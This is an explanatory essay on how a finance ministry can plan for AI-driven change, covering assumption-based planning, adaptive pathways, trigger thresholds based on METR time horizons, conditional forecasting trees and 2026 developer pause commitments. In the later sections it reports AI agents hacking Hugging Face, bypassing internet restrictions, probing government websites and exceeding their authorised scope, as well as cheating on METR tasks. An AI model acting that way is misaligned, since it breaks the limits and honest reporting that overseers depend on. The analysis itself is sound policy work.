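A ministry also has to find the places where its own plan would fail, which no published scenario will identify. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that RAND developed for the US Army, which was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead as the Cold War ended. The Army had been extending trends to a single most likely world. RAND's planners instead started from the existing plan and identified its assumptions.

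The first step is to list the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force a significant change of plan. Few organisations write these down, so planners have to find them in documents and interviews. The second step is to ask which could fail within the planning period. Outsiders are useful here because insiders tend to say what they think will happen rather than what could happen. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* calls the assumptions that survive both steps "load-bearing" and "vulnerable".

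Planners then choose signposts that would show an assumption weakening. They also define shaping actions to keep the assumption true and hedging actions to prepare for its failure. Dewar and his colleagues recommend finding hedging actions by writing a story in which the assumption has already failed and working out how the organisation would respond. The parts of that response that can't wait become the hedging actions.

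For the finance ministry, the result might look like this:

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical wages keep bringing in tax | Payroll records for clerical jobs | Help employers retrain clerks they would otherwise dismiss | Draft a tax on profits |
| The country can tax profits from AI | Share of spending on AI that goes abroad | Negotiate tax treaties | Draft a tax on purchases of AI services |
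| Lenders keep buying government bonds | Interest rates on new bonds | Publish a credible long-term budget | Build up the reserve |

The ministry can't do all of this at once, so Dewar and colleagues use a short sequence of questions to decide what must start now. Officials first ask whether there will be a warning before the assumption fails. If the warning will come early enough for the action to take effect, the ministry can wait for the signpost. If it would come too late, officials should act immediately. If there will be no warning, they ask whether they could act fast enough after the failure, and if not, they should also act immediately.

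Lenders can lose confidence in an afternoon, but a reserve takes years to build, so the ministry should start on it now. A treaty also takes years, while a company can move its profits abroad much sooner. The tax on purchases could probably wait if officials could draft a short law within a few months of seeing the money leave.

Choosing the signposts is harder than the table makes it look. The Army assumed, for example, that the United States would remain the world's policeman. A single United Nations intervention wouldn't have shown that this had changed, and Dewar and colleagues doubt that even seven in a row would have been unambiguous. Similarly, one bank dismissing its clerks proves little. The ministry should decide in advance how many such cases would be enough, and what would count against them. It should also prefer signposts that nobody has a reason to fake. A company that sells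 AI may exaggerate how many jobs it replaces, and an employer in trouble may blame AI for ordinary layoffs.

A hedge can also defeat a shaping action. Someone facing a wild animal may do best to stand still and look fierce, because backing away for a head start may provoke an attack. If the ministry announced that it was drafting a tax on AI profits, some companies might move abroad earlier. The precaution for the first assumption in the table would then have caused the second to fail.

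The best business example in the RAND study is Shell, which in the 1980s was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field in the North Atlantic. The project relied on gas prices staying high, which depended partly on an informal European limit of 35% on Soviet oil and gas. Shell's planners wrote a scenario in which the Soviet Union opened up, and named politicians and economists whose rise would be a signpost, including Mikhail Gorbachev. Shell tried to cut the platform's cost and avoided paying high prices for other oil companies. When oil prices fell, it bought reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

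The account comes from Peter Schwartz, who took Shell's method into consulting and had an incentive to remember its successes. Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that following one plan over time can't prove their method works without a competing plan to compare it with. They rely instead on Army planners having found it useful.

### Adaptive pathways

Assumption-Based Planning protects a single plan, whereas *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method for moving between several. The method assumes that every policy will eventually stop working. A policy's tipping point is the condition under which it no longer meets its objectives, and its sell-by date is when that happens, which differs between scenarios.

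Planners begin by defining success and comparing it with a range of futures in which the government does nothing new. They list possible actions, estimate when each would stop working, and discard the ineffective ones. They then arrange the rest into pathways, in which a new action replaces the previous one when it stops working. After choosing a few preferred pathways, they add signposts, triggers and emergency measures. The plan states what to do now, what can wait, and what must be done now to keep later options open.

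The team draws the pathways like a metro map, with transfer stations where a policy ends. In its example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. One replacement lasts only about five more years. Two others work for a century in every scenario, and a fourth does so in all but one. The cheapest replacement could be a poor choice if it soon requires paying for a second change.

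The method's first test was water management in the Dutch part of the Rhine delta. The team used expert judgement and early model results to estimate that the existing plan for the IJsselmeer, a large freshwater lake, would meet its objectives for about 30 years, and that improvements could add about 10. The map also showed conflicts between options. If the government protected the area from floods with large pumps and kept the lake at its present level, it could no longer store extra fresh water by raising the lake. The team simplified the case heavily and offered it as an illustration, so it shows that planners can use the method but not that their plans turn out better.

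The finance ministry can work out when its reserve will run out. In the earlier example, the annual loss grows by £*x* billion each year, so the total loss after *T* years is £*xT*²/2 billion and a £10 billion reserve lasts √(20/*x*) years. If the new tax law needs 18 months, the latest time to start it is 18 months before the reserve runs out.

| Annual loss grows each year by | The reserve lasts | Latest time to start the law |
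|---|---|---|
| £1.25 billion | 4 years | 2½ years after losses begin |
| £5 billion | 2 years | 6 months after losses begin |
| £10 billion | 17 months | 1 month before losses begin |

Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, call this latest moment a decision node. In the last row, the node passes before the revenue figures show any loss. In the first two rows, a ministry that waits for those figures would act in time only if it quickly noticed the loss and agreed on its size. In the second row, it would have six months to do both.

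One signpost is rarely enough, according to the same study. Measures close to the cause of a change usually move earlier, while measures of its effects are more convincing to the people who have to act. Dutch planners watch global sea level as well as the level on their own coast, because the global figure is less noisy. They also count the alarms for closing storm barriers, which happen more often than closures and so reveal a change sooner. The ministry could start drafting based on the time horizon, which is close to the cause, and wait for evidence from payroll records, which are close to the effect, before asking parliament to vote.

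Haasnoot and colleagues want a signpost to be measurable, early and reliable, to convince the officials responsible, and to fit how they already make decisions. The Dutch government's water programme shows why the last two criteria matter. It set up a group of ten experts to watch for signals, but some people involved doubted the need for the group because the programme already used scenarios and revised its plans every six years. When the experts reported signs of faster sea-level rise, the programme paid for research but did not change its construction schedule. That was reasonable for a slow change with expensive remedies, but someone planning for AI who revised a plan every six years might miss more than fifteen doublings of the time horizon.

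### Calculating the trigger from the lead time

A growing quantity keeps growing while a government gets ready. If it doubles every *D* months and an action takes *L* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) before the action takes effect. The government therefore has to start when

trigger level = critical level × 2^(−*L*/*D*)

Suppose the tax law takes 18 months to pass and must be in force when AI can complete tasks of 167 hours, a month of full-time work. If task length doubles every four months, it will double 4.5 times before the law passes, so the trigger is 167 × 2^(−4.5), or about 7 hours. If it doubles every seven months, the trigger is about 28 hours. The 167-hour threshold is a guess about when employers would start to replace clerks in large numbers, and deserves as much scrutiny as the doubling time.

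Choosing the wrong trigger has different consequences in each direction:

| The ministry starts at | If the doubling time is 4 months | If it is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | The law is on time | It is 13 to 14 months early |
| 28 hours | It is nearly 8 months late | It is on time |

By this calculation, the ministry may already have missed its trigger. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. With the base case's doubling time of 129 days, the horizon would reach 167 hours in June 2027. A law that officials began in February 2026 would take effect in August 2027, two months late, and each month they wait adds another month.

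Planners can recover some of that time by shortening the lead time. If consultation and drafting take 12 of the 18 months and the ministry completes them in advance, only 6 months remain. The trigger rises to 59 hours with a four-month doubling time and 92 hours with a seven-month one. These figures differ by a factor of 1.6 instead of 3.8, so the ministry has less need to know the doubling time. Preparing in advance is often a better use of money than improving the forecast.

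The lead time should include the delay before anyone outside the company knows the result. METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added it to its public chart on 8 May. Adding two months to the ministry's original four-month lead time would lower its trigger from about 7 hours to 5.

### False alarms, late alarms and measures that fail

Even a correctly calculated trigger can go off at the wrong time. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, a range of 3.5 doublings, or 14 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. A system's score could therefore cross the ministry's 7-hour trigger by luck, or stay below it even though the system's underlying ability had passed 7 hours.

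Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If a reading wrongly crosses the trigger one time in 20 and the ministry checks 12 independent readings, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Requiring two crossings in a row cuts that chance to less than 3%, but the ministry then has to wait for another leading system, and that wait also counts toward the lead time.

How cautious to be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *F* be the cost of acting when there was no need and *M* the cost of failing to act when there was. Acting is cheaper on average when the probability that the action will prove necessary is above

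*F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose, for illustration, that drafting the law costs £5 million and needing it without having a draft costs £2 billion. The ministry should start drafting if the chance of needing the law is above 0.25%. If passing the tax too early would cost £1 billion in lost investment and passing it too late would cost £2 billion, parliament should wait until the chance is above a third. Each stage needs its own trigger because a cheap, reversible step requires less evidence than an expensive one.

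A measure may also stop working just as it approaches the trigger. A ministry that chose 28 hours in early 2026 would have set its trigger in a range where METR considered its measurements unreliable. METR added longer tasks that November, but a law can't depend on a test organisation being ready in time. Cheating can also make the result ambiguous. The horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR treated cheating, so the system either fell short of the 28-hour trigger or passed it easily.

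If crossing the trigger brings new duties or taxes, developers would have a reason to choose tests on which their systems do badly, or to release a system just below the limit. The ministry can reduce this risk by adding a different kind of signpost, such as the number of tax cases AI completes without correction. It should also write down what happens if the measure fails. For example, it could require officials to start drafting after six months without a valid reading, so that a broken test does not delay action.

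### Conditional trees

All of this assumes that the ministry knows which events to watch. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find them systematically. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), interviewers asked 21 experts and 3 superforecasters how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and then which events would substantially change their answer. Each event had to have at least about a 10% chance of happening, given any earlier events in the same chain. The interviewers joined the events into trees, in which each branch has its own probability of extinction, and a team turned the events into 75 questions with clear rules for deciding the answer.

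The study ranks questions by value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to change their belief. A dramatic event scores badly if it almost certainly won't happen. Let *U* be the final outcome and *C* the event. Uncertainty about an outcome with probability *p* is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is zero when the outcome is certain either way and highest at 50%. The value of information is the uncertainty now, minus the average uncertainty after learning whether *C* happened:

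H(P(*U*)) − [P(*C*) H(P(*U* | *C*)) + P(not *C*) H(P(*U* | not *C*))]

Dividing by H(P(*U*)) gives the share of the uncertainty that the answer would remove.

Suppose the ministry sees a 20% chance that revenue from wage taxes will fall by a tenth by 2030, and it is considering two signposts. The first is the sudden appearance of a superintelligence, which has a 1% chance of happening and would raise the estimate to 90%. The second is a large employer replacing most of its clerks, which has a 40% chance of happening. It would raise the estimate to 35%, and its absence would lower it to 10%. On average, watching for the superintelligence would remove 2.3% of the ministry's uncertainty, while watching the employer would remove 9.3%, about four times as much, even though it is the less dramatic event.

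For extinction from AI, the researchers tested 13 of the new questions on eight superforecasters, who put the risk at 0.25% on average, and most of them on a group of experts, who put it at about 17%. These are some of the results, with "risk if it happens" as a multiple of the person's earlier estimate, averaged over the group:

| Event | Superforecasters: uncertainty removed | Risk if it happens | Experts: uncertainty removed | Risk if it happens |
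|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, moving freely or using their money | 3.6% | 13.4 times | 1.3% | 1.9 times |
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people by accident and the response is ineffective | 6.3% | 23.2 times | Not asked | Not asked |
| By 2050, developers try to disable a costly AI that has sought power | 1.6% | 2.4 times | 3.0% | 1.4 times |
| By 2070, no highly capable AI shows good evidence of being safe | 0.4% | 0.8 times | 14.7% | 1.5 times |

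Nine of the 13 new questions were more informative than all ten popular questions the team took from forecasting websites. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average. But even the superforecasters' best question would remove only about 6% of their uncertainty. No single event in the study would settle the argument, and the superforecasters and experts would learn most from different events. The superforecasters wanted to see concrete harm, while the experts gave more weight to whether developers had made their systems safe.

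The rankings are fragile because at most eight people in each group answered any question, so one strong opinion could move an event to the top. Some of the forecasts were also snap judgements. Between two rounds, two superforecasters raised their estimates of extinction risk, one from 1% to 4.2%, which lifted the group's average from about 0.25% to 0.94%. The study is stronger evidence for the method than for any particular list of warning signs.

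One event may already have come close to a yes on the question about seeking power, which includes AI systems that hack or infiltrate important systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026. The question's detailed rules determine whether containing those agents counts as trying to disable the AI. The experts' average answer in 2023 was that a yes would raise their estimate of the risk by 40%.

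People may not change their minds as much as they expect to. *CruxBench* (2026), which scores AI models on the questions they write, addresses this with a forecasting website's probabilities from before and after each event. Similar comparisons may become possible for ten of the conditional-tree questions, which have been open for public forecasts on Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) since August 2024.

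An informative event is not necessarily a decision point. McCaslin and colleagues didn't require the events in a tree to cause the outcome, so preventing one might not change the outcome. The most informative event can also come too late to serve as a trigger. For example, a government should not wait for a million deaths before it prepares a response, even if they would be very informative. It should first remove every event likely to happen after its deadline, then rank the rest.

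### Triggers in practice

AI companies have tried to set triggers for themselves. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) proposes a standard form for these. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and will delay its work if they aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to stop users from obtaining that help. People can agree on this response even if they disagree about when such a model will arrive.

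The events of 2026 tested this idea and several related ones:

| Case | Trigger fixed in advance? | Did events meet it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical cyber level | Yes, in words | Yes, in OpenAI's judgement | Stronger controls and a restricted release |
| OpenAI's training pauses | No specific public trigger | Not applicable | Temporary pauses and a shelved release |
| Anthropic's pause pledge | Yes, in words | Anthropic announced no pause under it | Anthropic removed the pledge |
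| EU duties for high-risk AI | Yes, a date | No, legislators moved it first | Delay to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, a date | Due on 1 January 2027 | Registration from November 2026 |

OpenAI's cyber level comes closest to Karnofsky's model. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, described the High and Critical levels in advance. In February 2026, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, OpenAI treated a model as High in cyber for the first time, as a precaution. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new controls. OpenAI confirmed the Critical level in *Path to Astra* on 1 September and began the release two days later, limiting the full cyber abilities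 to a small group of testers.

The early pause was good practice because OpenAI acted on a weak signal. But OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, judged when Astra had crossed it and decided which safeguards were enough. Only seven months passed between the first High launch and the first Critical one. Any safeguard that took a year to build would have been late unless the company had started building it before reaching High.

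OpenAI's training pauses followed incidents. After the Hugging Face intrusion, it stopped one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September it announced a broader pause. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, attributed this to an agent that got around internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press connected it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards, a condition outsiders cannot measure. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. These decisions show that a leading developer can stop, at least for a while, without a published trigger, but not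 that it would do so again.

Anthropic's case shows how easily a company can withdraw a trigger. It had pledged in its policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that policy, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company had a serious argument, since a pause by one developer achieves little if a less careful rival takes its place. The old pledge also arguably failed the first test for a decision point. But a significant lead is hard to define, and with several developers close together, Anthropic might rarely have one.

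Anthropic paused some of its work that summer anyway. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes halting outside cyber evaluations and suspending its riskier training environments for several weeks. A planner should therefore treat a company's pledge, or the lack of one, as weak evidence of what it will do. A ministry whose plan depends on a developer pausing is relying on a decision it doesn't control.

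Laws are harder to withdraw than company policies, but legislators can still change when they take effect. The EU's duties for many high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, with a later date for AI built into certain regulated products, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. In the finance ministry's base case, the time horizon grows about 14-fold during a 16-month delay. Legislators chose a much shorter lead time for the same law's new bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from December 2026.

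New York's RAISE Act, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, is a realistic example of the lead time for a fairly narrow law. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and it takes effect about 18 months later. In less than half that time, between GPT-5 and Mythos Preview, the best measured time horizon rose from under 4 hours to at least 16. A fixed start date is easy for anyone to check, but it doesn't come sooner when AI improves faster than legislators expected. A law's duties could instead start on a fixed date or when independent tests find that AI has a specified ability, whichever comes first.
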